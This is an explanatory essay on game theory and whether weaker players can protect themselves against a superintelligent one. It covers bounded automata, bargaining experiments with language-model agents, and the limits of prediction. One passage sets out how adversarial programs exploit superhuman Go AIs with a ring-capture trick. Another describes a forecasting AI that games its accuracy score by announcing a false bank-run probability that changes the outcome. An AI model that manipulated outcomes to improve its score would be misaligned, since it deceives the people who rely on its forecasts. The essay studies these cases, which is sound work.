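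A program can beat every human it plays and still be highly exploitable, as attacks on superhuman Go programs have shown. Niemeijer's three-week search for a weakness in Ataraxos is some evidence that it has no obvious one, but 20 games are too few to rule out a subtle one.

### How far the evidence reaches

Sokota and colleagues think that their approach makes practical AI possible for many strategic problems, provided that someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. The simulator for Generals.io produces more than 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor, so the program could play itself until it had made nearly every common mistake many times. But nobody can simulate the collapse of a coalition government nearly as accurately. A negotiator who learns from real cases might see a few hundred in a career, and the other side in each may have learned from a different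 set of cases.

The rules of these games also don't change, and every game ends with a clear result. In politics or business, the weaker side can often change the game by finding an ally, going to court or refusing to deal with the stronger side. It can also be unclear who won, as when a company gets the price it wanted from a supplier but loses that supplier a year later.

Games with hidden information also leave room for luck. The best humans won between 5% and 36% of their games against Ataraxos, Obscuro and the Generals.io program. A player who wins 74% of games, as the Generals.io program did against one of its two opponents, can't be relied on to win a single decisive game. But over 21 equally important games, the same player has a 99% chance of winning the majority. The strategic dominance a skill advantage provides therefore depends on whether the stakes rest on one contest or are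 spread over many.

These differences limit how much we can infer from game results, but they don't support the argument from intractability. If a superintelligence were no better at diplomacy than a good diplomat, the reason would more likely be that it lacked practice, information or bargaining power than that diplomacy is NEXP-hard. A more general system may also need less practice than these programs did. Language models learned to play passable poker mostly from text, and they got much better within three years without anyone building them a simulator.

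## Can a weaker player protect itself against a stronger one?

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the predictor, wins a unit from the other if the choices match and loses a unit if they differ. If the second player flips a fair coin, the predictor guesses right half the time, however clever it is, so its average winnings are zero. If the second player chooses heads 60% of the time, the predictor can guess heads in every round and win an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per round.

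The coin guarantees the player this game's minimax value of zero as long as each flip stays secret, just as the 40–60 mixture protects the penalty kicker. The player doesn't need to understand the predictor.

People do much worse without a coin. When they try to imitate coin flips, they typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, because long runs don't look random to them. A predictor who always guesses a switch wins 0.2 units per round, even if heads and tails come up equally often overall. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for patterns in people's choices, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition* (Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi) suggests that playing such games well without a coin requires people to stop repeating whatever paid off and start forming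 beliefs about the opponent, which some may never do.

### Machines with limited memory

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who randomise only once, when they choose a machine to play for them, rather than flipping a coin in every round. The machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies one action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. The number of states measures how complicated the machine's strategy can be.

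Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and each player's payoff is their average per round. The weaker player uses an automaton with $n$ states, and the stronger player uses one with $Q(n)$ states. Ben-Porath proved that if $\ln Q(n)/n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the minimax value of a single round. An opponent with $n^2$ or even $n^{100}$ states therefore gains almost nothing from its extra states once $n$ is large enough.

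The weaker player can protect itself by secretly drawing a sequence of $n$ moves at random, using the minimax probabilities, and building an automaton that repeats it forever. The opponent can carry information from one cycle to the next only in its own state. Suppose the game is matching pennies and the cycle is 1,000 moves long. For any fixed starting state, each of the opponent's guesses depends only on that state and the moves so far in the cycle, so it has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that at least 600 of the 1,000 guesses are right is about one in 7 billion. An opponent with a million states has a million possible starting states, so the chance that at least one of them leads to this many correct guesses is at most about one in 7,000. In general, the chance for one starting state shrinks exponentially with $n$, so the opponent needs exponentially many states to compensate.

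Ben-Porath also showed that an opponent with about $n^{cn}$ states, for some constant $c$, can work out which $n$-state automaton it is facing and then respond perfectly. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a much tighter bound for odds and evens, which is the same game as matching pennies. A machine with about $2^n$ states, times a polynomial, can win all but finitely many rounds against every automaton with $n$ states, and no machine with far fewer than $2^n$ states can do this.

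An exponentially larger opponent can still be easy to build, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A notebook with room for 1,000 coin flips already has $2^{1000}$ possible states. An opponent who knows that the weaker player is repeating a cycle of 1,000 moves can write down the first 1,000 and win every round after that. A secret cycle is safe only from opponents that can't store it, and an ordinary computer can store billions of moves. The theorem also measures only how hard a strategy is to carry out, not how hard it is to find.

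According to *Growth of Strategy Sets*, a player with limited memory can also guarantee the minimax value against an opponent who remembers everything. At round $t$, the player needs to remember only the last $K \log t$ rounds, for some constant $K$. With the natural logarithm, that is about $14K$ rounds at round one million, and it becomes a tiny share of the game as play continues.

Without randomness, though, the weaker player cannot protect itself at matching pennies. Fortnow and Whang proved in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that a single program can win almost every round against any deterministic finite automaton, after a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size. The program uses polynomial time per round, and its memory can grow during the game. It builds a model of its opponent, corrects the model after every loss, and can stop refining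 it once it knows enough to find a loop in which it always wins. A one-state machine that flips a coin would hold the same program to an expected payoff of zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker automaton can also defend itself by withholding cooperation. It could, for example, defect until its opponent happens to play one particular sequence of 30 moves, and then cooperate for as long as the opponent defects. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs, the opponent gets at most 1 per round before finding the sequence and 4 per round afterwards. The automaton needs only 31 states, but there are about a billion sequences to try, so no program can find the right one quickly in every case. This defence doesn't work in matching pennies, because the predictor can win a unit whichever side the automaton shows.

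### Exploiting an opponent safely

A player who chooses by flipping a fair coin only breaks even on average, even against someone who always guesses heads. To profit from that habit, the player has to show tails more than half the time, and then loses on average if the opponent was faking the habit and switches to guessing tails. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when a player can exploit an opponent and still be sure of getting at least the minimax value.

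Their answer depends on gifts, their term for mistakes that lose value even against an equilibrium player. Ordinary matching pennies has none, since every action does equally well against the equilibrium strategy of flipping a fair coin. Suppose the opponent has a third action, which is to forfeit the round and lose one unit to the player. If the opponent ever does this, the player is a unit ahead and can risk that unit in later rounds. The player could show tails for certain in one round, or show tails 60% of the time for five rounds, risking an expected loss of 0.2 units in each. Even if the opponent anticipates this perfectly, the player's expected total is at least zero.

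Lucky wins don't count as gifts. Suppose a player bets a unit on a coin flip in the first round and risks a unit in the second only after winning. Against an opponent who anticipates this, half the time the player wins a unit and then loses it, and half the time the player loses a unit and stops, so the average loss is half a unit.

In poker, weak players constantly make gifts, such as paying to stay in with hopeless cards. A stronger player can stake what it gains from these gifts on exploiting their subtler habits, at no overall risk. A weaker player is therefore less safe in complicated games, where gifts are hard to avoid, than in matching pennies, where they are impossible.

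### How amateurs' tactics beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. These attackers learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of through self-play. When planning a move, they could run KataGo's neural network to see how it would reply.

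The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing its network's top move without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule added.

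The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it lost 72% of games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

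Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they aren't better at Go than KataGo. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

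KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The old attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the new version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two more ambitious defences. In one, the attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the vulnerability.

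| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training, including on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used variants of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that gets the program to give away two stones for no reason. An attacker using it won 91% of games against a version of the program that searched 512 positions per move, after training with 6% of that version's computation.

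These results show that skill against normal opponents doesn't guarantee safety against unusual ones, even in a zero-sum game with no hidden information. But the weaker side had some advantages that it might not have against a superintelligence. It could practise indefinitely against a copy of its opponent that never learned from its defeats. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used these weaknesses before a computer search found them. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. A system that retrained itself after losing might therefore fix each weakness faster than its opponents could find the next one.

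### When the guarantee isn't available

The minimax guarantee holds only if the weaker player knows the game's actual options and payoffs. Suppose the goalkeeper in the penalty game has secretly practised diving left, which cuts the scoring rate of left shots against that dive from 30% to 10%. A kicker who still shoots left 40% of the time scores only 52% of the time if the goalkeeper always dives left. Shooting left a third of the time would guarantee a scoring rate of about 57%. If the opponent has an option that the player has never imagined, the player's calculation may be off by far more.

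The player also has to be able to compute the strategy. Chess has a minimax strategy, but nobody knows what it is, so it doesn't help a grandmaster against an engine. In such games the weaker player may have to rely on luck, and how much luck can help depends on the format. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) gives the example of a chess player with two styles. Playing offensively, she wins 45% of games and loses 55%. Playing defensively, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws 75%.

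The weaker player loses on average with either style, but she is more likely than her opponent to win a two-game match. She plays offensively in the first game, then defensively if she won it and offensively if she lost. She wins the match with probability 0.45 × 0.85, or about 38%, and loses it with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. In a long match, she almost certainly loses. But if her defensive style always produced a draw, she could attack until she was ahead and then draw every remaining game. In a very long match, this would succeed 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, of the time. Being able to stop while ahead can therefore help a player more than being slightly stronger. These results assume that the stronger player never changes style in response.

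Finally, the guarantee may not be worth much. A goalkeeper who plays perfectly in the original penalty game still concedes 60% of the time. In general-sum games, the amount a player can guarantee is often far below what they hope to get.

### Commitment

Suppose a large company offers a small supplier a bad contract. The supplier can sign or refuse. If it refuses, the company can either offer fair terms or start a costly legal fight. The payoffs are as follows:

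| | Company | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier signs | 8 | 2 |
| Supplier refuses, company offers fair terms | 5 | 5 |
| Supplier refuses, company fights | 3 | 0 |

Once the supplier has refused, the company does better by offering fair terms than by fighting. A supplier who understands this will refuse, and both get 5. But suppose the company can commit in advance to fighting, perhaps by giving the case to lawyers who have no authority to settle. The supplier then gets 0 by refusing and 2 by signing, so it signs, and the company gets 8 without fighting.

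The commitment doesn't have to be certain. If the company will fight with probability $f$, refusing is worth $5(1-f)$ to the supplier, which is less than 2 whenever $f$ is above 60%. Signing is then the supplier's best choice, and it gets 2, the amount it can always guarantee itself. It would gain nothing by randomising or by predicting the company better.

Weaker players can make commitments too. If the supplier belongs to an association that heavily fines members for signing such contracts, and it commits before the company does, the company's best response is to offer fair terms. Intelligence probably helps a player find commitments that others will believe, but laws, reputation and moving first also help.

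A machine may also be able to steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers without any explicit threat. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) found that when people and machines adapt to each other, the machine's learning algorithm can determine which of several equilibria they reach.

### Coalitions

Suppose there are two suppliers, and each gets 5 if both refuse. The company announces that if only one signs, that supplier will get 6 and the other will get 1, and that if both sign, each will get 2. Signing is better for each supplier whatever the other does, since 6 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 1. Both therefore sign and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had refused. The company doesn't need great intelligence to do this, and the suppliers could prevent it by making a binding agreement to refuse.

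The stronger side can also gain by bringing in an ally. Suppose a fugitive hides in one of two houses, and two searchers can make an arrest only if they both go to the right one. If all three choose independently at random, the searchers succeed a quarter of the time. If the searchers can secretly agree on a random house, they succeed half the time, whichever house the fugitive picks. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, point out that opponents may be able to coordinate like this against a player with limited memory, for example by taking a shared signal from earlier rounds that the player has forgotten.

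### Bargaining

In the standard model of bargaining, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns to propose how to split a sum of money, which loses value with every round of delay. Suppose a payment one round later is worth a fraction $δ_1$ of its value to the first player and $δ_2$ to the second. Let $x$ be the share the first player gets when making the offer, and $y$ the share the second player gets when making the offer. Each has to offer the other just as much as the other would get by waiting:

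$$1 - x = δ_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = δ_1\, x, \qquad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1 - δ_2}{1 - δ_1 δ_2}.$$

If both fractions are 0.9, the first player gets about 53%. If the second player is less patient, with a fraction of 0.8, the first player gets about 71%. Both players in this model reason perfectly, so the difference comes entirely from how patient they are.

Experiments with language models fit this fairly well. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about demand for a product. Each agent's instructions included the cost of delay for both sides. Of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced, these patience settings accounted for 90%. A company that uses such an agent can tell it to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is.

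Stronger models got somewhat better deals against weaker ones from the same company. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models.

Capability most clearly helped models avoid contracts that would lose them money. A negotiator can always refuse such a contract, which is the simplest protection in bargaining. One side accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-level models, and none of those between the strongest. A program that checked each contract for a loss before signing would give a weak negotiator the same protection.

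Capability also mattered in a small real market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the company ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger agent got better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly reports that, among Qwen models of six sizes, larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

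Other experiments, mostly with older models, had less consistent results. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o was a far better seller than GPT-3.5, but it won less often than GPT-3.5 when moving first in a game about splitting a sum. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models mostly ignored their bargaining position, and conceded more when they had good alternatives and plenty of time than when they didn't. A more capable system would presumably stop wasting these advantages. None of these experiments tested people against a far better negotiator, so they don't show how large the gap would become.

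### Does access to an AI's strategy prevent its dominance?

Attackers found KataGo's weaknesses because they could study a copy of it. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, argues more generally that such access limits what an AI can do. The paper proves that four assumptions about a human and a machine can't all be true: the human is rational, the machine can't predict the human's strategy, the human has access to the machine's strategy, and the machine is superhuman. On this view, governments could prevent dominance by giving selected researchers access to advanced AI systems and restricting access to data that would make people predictable.

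Chess illustrates why access to a copy of the stronger player might matter. Someone with a copy of a chess engine could play two games against that engine, one with each colour, and use the copy to choose every move. They would be as strong as the engine, so on average it wouldn't outscore them over the two games.

The theorem depends on a very demanding definition of "superhuman". According to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), the machine must outperform humans in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones, and Ismail concludes that the other three assumptions rule out such a machine. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that only breaks even at matching pennies but dominates most other games. Such a machine could still win every important negotiation, lawsuit and election.

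Access is also hard to get. Publishing a neural network doesn't reveal what strategy it follows, and finding KataGo's flaw took a large computer search. People can learn the probabilities of a machine that randomises, but not its next move, and if the machine keeps learning, their knowledge of it goes out of date. The rationality assumption is just as strong, because it requires the human to find a best response to whatever the machine does, which is infeasible in a game as large as no-limit poker.

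Of the four assumptions, unpredictability is the easiest to arrange in matching pennies, where a player only has to flip a coin. It is much less useful to the supplier, who would only lose money by refusing at random once the company had committed to fight. Access doesn't help the supplier either, because the company wants its commitment to be public. The supplier signs only if it knows the consequences of refusing.

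## Are there theoretical limits on predicting another agent?

A player who chooses by flipping a secret coin is unpredictable, but people make most of their decisions without one. A rival who can predict those decisions may not need to solve the game at all. Three things could prevent such predictions. The calculation might take too long, however much data the rival has. The agent being predicted might also be predicting the rival, so that each forecast depends on the other. And people who hear a forecast about themselves may change what they do.

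### Responding to a known machine

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. A finite automaton needs only two states to play it. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Someone who knows they are facing tit-for-tat can draw its states as two points, with an arrow for each action they could take, and look for the loop with the highest average payoff. Cooperating forever averages 3 per round, alternating between defecting and cooperating averages 2, and defecting forever averages 1.

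The same method works against an automaton with a thousand states, since a computer can easily search a thousand points with two arrows each. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) showed that finding a best response takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is hard otherwise. Several automata act like one large automaton with a state for every combination of their states, so ten opponents with ten states each act like one with $10^{10}$ states.

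Christos Papadimitriou later showed that the problem is NP-complete even with one opponent if the responding automaton can have only a limited number of states. The player then has to decide which parts of the history to forget. The problem is also hard when the player doesn't know which of many automata it is facing, unless there is a fixed limit on the number of candidates.

Opponents that can run ordinary programs are harder still. Chen and Tang found in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (2017) that computing a best response to a program with limited running time is much harder than running the program. The problem is NP-complete if the program's running time is polynomial in the number of rounds.

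To see why, imagine an opponent that knows which of the 150 employees in the committee problem get along. It reads the player's first 150 moves as a list of committee members, so cooperating in round 7 puts employee 7 on the committee. If the list contains exactly fifteen people who all get along, the opponent cooperates forever. Otherwise it defects forever. The opponent can check the list quickly, but to get it to cooperate, the player has to solve the committee problem.

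Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best response that another automaton could play. A general-purpose computer can always work out what that response is, although there may be no automaton that can. But if the opponent can be any computer program, then in many games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some opponents have no best response that a program could play.

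### Learning a machine by watching it

A predictor usually has to learn how an opponent works by observing its behaviour. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* proves that this can be as hard as breaking well-known encryption systems.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages and collect as many pairs of original and encrypted messages as they like. Each pair shows what a machine containing the private key would output when given the encrypted message. A learning algorithm that could use these pairs to predict the machine's output for new encrypted messages would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that fairly small logical formulae and automata can do enough of the decryption for this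 argument to apply to them. If the encryption is secure, learning to predict them is hard however the learner represents what it has learned, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing.

Fortnow and Whang's program could learn to beat automata at matching pennies because it could choose moves that tested its model of them, whereas Kearns and Valiant's learner gets only examples that someone else has chosen. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* proves that, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, asking questions isn't enough to learn some richer classes, including logical formulae and combinations of several automata. A large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, so these proofs may not apply to every future predictor.

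In *Learning to Impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum studied a task closer to predicting a person. Bob and Alice share a secret, and Bob's behaviour depends on the secret and on everything that has happened so far. Eve watches them and then tries to take Bob's place without Alice noticing.

If Eve has unlimited computing power, the number of observations she needs depends on the secret's entropy, which is the amount of information in it. She can consider every secret that fits what she has seen and average their predictions. Let $D_t$ be the amount, in bits, by which her forecast in round $t$ is expected to fall short of the forecast she would make if she knew the secret. Every time Bob surprises her, she learns something about the secret, and she can't learn more than it contains. So if the secret has entropy $H$,

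$$D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + \dots \le H.$$

With a secret of 100 random bits, her forecasts can fall short by 0.1 bits or more in at most 1,000 rounds.

If Eve's computing power is limited, the result depends on whether one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. If one-way functions exist, even a very simple Bob can be safe from an efficient Eve. If they don't, an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate any efficient Bob almost as well as an unlimited Eve could. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

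People probably don't behave like these hard cases. A cryptographic Bob does exact arithmetic with a long random key, so two nearly identical situations can lead to unrelated actions. People tend to act similarly in similar situations, and few could do a single step of modern encryption in their heads. A person can behave like Bob by letting an encryption program decide, just as they can flip a coin. But when people follow their habits, no theorem implies that the habits are hard to learn.

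Missing data is a more ordinary obstacle. A person's memories contain far more than 100 bits, and an outsider has seen very little of the behaviour that would reveal them. But most of those memories don't affect whether the person will accept a particular job offer, so a predictor doesn't need to learn them all.

### Two players who predict each other

In the cases so far, the agent being predicted wasn't trying to predict anyone. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that two perfectly rational players can prevent each other from making good predictions, however much computing power they have.

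Players A and B play a version of matching pennies once a day, with snacks as prizes. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each snack, and each tries to learn the probabilities with which the other will choose heads and tails.

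Suppose A's forecast makes heads the better choice, so A will certainly play heads. If B is a good predictor, B will foresee this and play tails. But then A should have foreseen that and played tails too. So if both players forecast well, at least one of them must be randomising. A rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to them.

For a numerical example, suppose the usual payoffs are 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but B values winning with tails at 1.03. If B expects A to play heads with probability $p$, then heads is worth $1 - 2p$ to B and tails is worth $2.03p - 1$. These are equal only if

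$$p = \frac{2}{4.03} \approx 0.4963.$$

B therefore randomises only if B's forecast is exactly 2/4.03. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so B's learning method can produce at most about a million different forecasts. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of those forecasts would make B randomise is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds.

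This argument assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players. It applies when small random changes are made to the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. The players can use any learning method based on the actions they have observed. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

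The theorem relies on players responding to arbitrarily small differences in payoff. In the example, if B's forecast were 0.4964, tails would be better by about 0.0005 units. A player who flipped a coin in such cases would lose almost nothing, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them. Foster and Young also note that only the players have trouble predicting. An outside observer may see clear patterns, such as heads and tails each coming up half the time in the long run. The theorem also requires only that at least one player fail to predict, so the other may predict well.

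### Learning and optimising at the same time

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives an example in which that kind of one-sided failure can occur. Two people repeatedly play matching pennies with known payoffs. Each believes the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or flipping a coin every round. Each gives all three some probability and updates these beliefs using Bayes's rule.

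Suppose that in the first round the player who wants to match shows heads and the other shows tails. The matcher now thinks "always tails" more likely than before, so switches to tails. The other player, having seen heads, thinks "always heads" more likely and sticks with tails. Both show tails in the second round, and the matcher wins. The other player has seen both heads and tails, so only the coin is still possible. Every choice is equally good against a coin, so this player may as well keep showing tails. The matcher can then win every round from the second onwards, while the other player attributes the losses to bad luck.

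The players go wrong because neither uses any of the three strategies they consider possible. Each plays a more complicated one that reacts to what the other does. We could add such strategies to the list, but the best response to the longer list would be even more complicated. Nachbar proved that in matching pennies, and in many other games, no reasonable list can both let players learn to predict any strategy an opponent might choose from it and contain a best response for each player.

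A "reasonable" list has to meet several conditions. For example, if it contains a strategy, it must also contain the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomising strategy might take. In matching pennies, any deterministic strategy loses every round to some other strategy, and the conditions ensure that this winning strategy is also on the list. A player who can learn to predict everything on the list can't be confident enough that the opponent won't use the winning strategy, so the deterministic strategy can't be a best response. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a larger class of games and beliefs.

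Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that an optimising opponent would use. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players want to make compatible choices. Mutual prediction is therefore a more serious problem when players' interests conflict.

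### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Nachbar was responding to a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They had shown that rational players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and come close to equilibrium, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. The bound on Eve's errors shows why a small probability is enough. If a player gives the true strategy a probability of one in a million, their forecasts fall short by at most about 20 bits in total.

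It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. For a long time, theorists knew only small examples. In one, each player in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response has the same form. But if each player also believes the other might play tit-for-tat, the best response no longer belongs to the set.

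*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with a probability above 50%?" The program may itself consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) had already studied these devices.

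Agents with access to the same oracle can reason about each other without contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when two outputs are equally likely. For example, a program could query the oracle about which output the program is more likely to give, and then give the other one. The oracle answers at random, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

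No computer can implement such an oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, but nobody can tell how close it is at any point. The program answers more and more questions with increasing accuracy, and revises earlier answers whenever it finds no consistent way to continue. Nobody could use this procedure to predict a competitor by a deadline.

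Even agents with an oracle can fail if they don't know the rules of the game. Suppose one matching-pennies player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. Each could do better but believes that trying anything else will probably lead to a reward of zero forever, so neither experiments and discovers the mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by having an agent pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, act on it for a while, and then pick again. If all the agents do this, their play converges to an approximate equilibrium.

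*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting and explained how it avoids the impossibility theorems. The solution's set of strategies violates Nachbar's condition on deterministic strategies, because it contains randomising strategies with no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because payoffs in this setting can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs just enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

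So perfectly rational agents can in principle predict each other, but only by using the same unattainable device. Because this solution treats all agents as equals, it doesn't cover the case where one is much more capable than the rest.

### When people hear the forecast

A public forecast can be wrong because people believed it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper on elections by Herbert Simon showed that public forecasts can be accurate despite this, which some social scientists at the time thought was impossible.

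Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support an underdog, so for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, the candidate loses 0.4 points. If the forecast is $f$, the result is

$$V(f) = 55 - 0.4(f - 50).$$

Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast of $f$ percent for a candidate, voters react so that the candidate gets $V(f) = 75 - 0.4f$ percent. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 53%, and if the pollster publishes 53%, the candidate gets 53.8%. A forecast is correct after voters react to it only if $V(f) = f$, which gives $f = 75/1.4$, or about 53.6%.

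Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. At a forecast of 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. When several quantities affect each other, a matching forecast still exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the forecast. With one quantity and a known reaction, a pollster can find it by repeatedly halving the range, but finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when there are many quantities.

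Trial and error may not work either. In the example, a pollster who kept publishing the previous result would get closer to 53.6% each time. But suppose the candidate lost 1.5 points for every point the forecast was above 50%, and gained 1.5 for every point it was below. The correct forecast would then be 52%, but the sequence would run 55%, 47.5%, 58.75% and so on, getting further away each time.

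If the reaction isn't continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's opponents form an alliance whenever a forecast gives the candidate 50% or more. The candidate gets 45% with the alliance and 55% without it, so every published forecast is wrong. Nachbar uses a similar reaction to show that no prediction rule works against every strategy. For any rule, there is an opponent who plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise. The rule's forecast is then always wrong by at least one half.

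Critics of Simon's proof objected that votes aren't continuous. This matters little in an election with millions of voters, where rounding to a whole vote changes the result by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a more serious problem in a model of an uncertain economy, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow range of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

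The forecaster also needs to know how people will react to the forecast. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) describes a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards whoever is ahead, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards whoever is behind. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

A strong bandwagon effect can make several forecasts self-fulfilling. If depositors withdraw their money whenever a trusted forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, then either "it will fail" or "it will survive" may prove correct if published. The forecaster can then decide what happens by choosing which one to publish.

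Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can also encourage manipulation. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an AI scored on forecasts that affect the world. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% plus 0.6 times the probability the AI announces. The honest forecast is 25%, since 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 25%. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for none), so the honest forecast has an expected penalty of about 0.19. If the AI announces 0%, the chance of a run falls to 10% and the expected penalty is only 0.10. The AI gets a better score by giving a false forecast that makes the world easier to predict. The paper proposes a training method that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, which leads the AI towards self-consistent forecasts, such as 25% here.

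### A stronger predictor with a secret forecast

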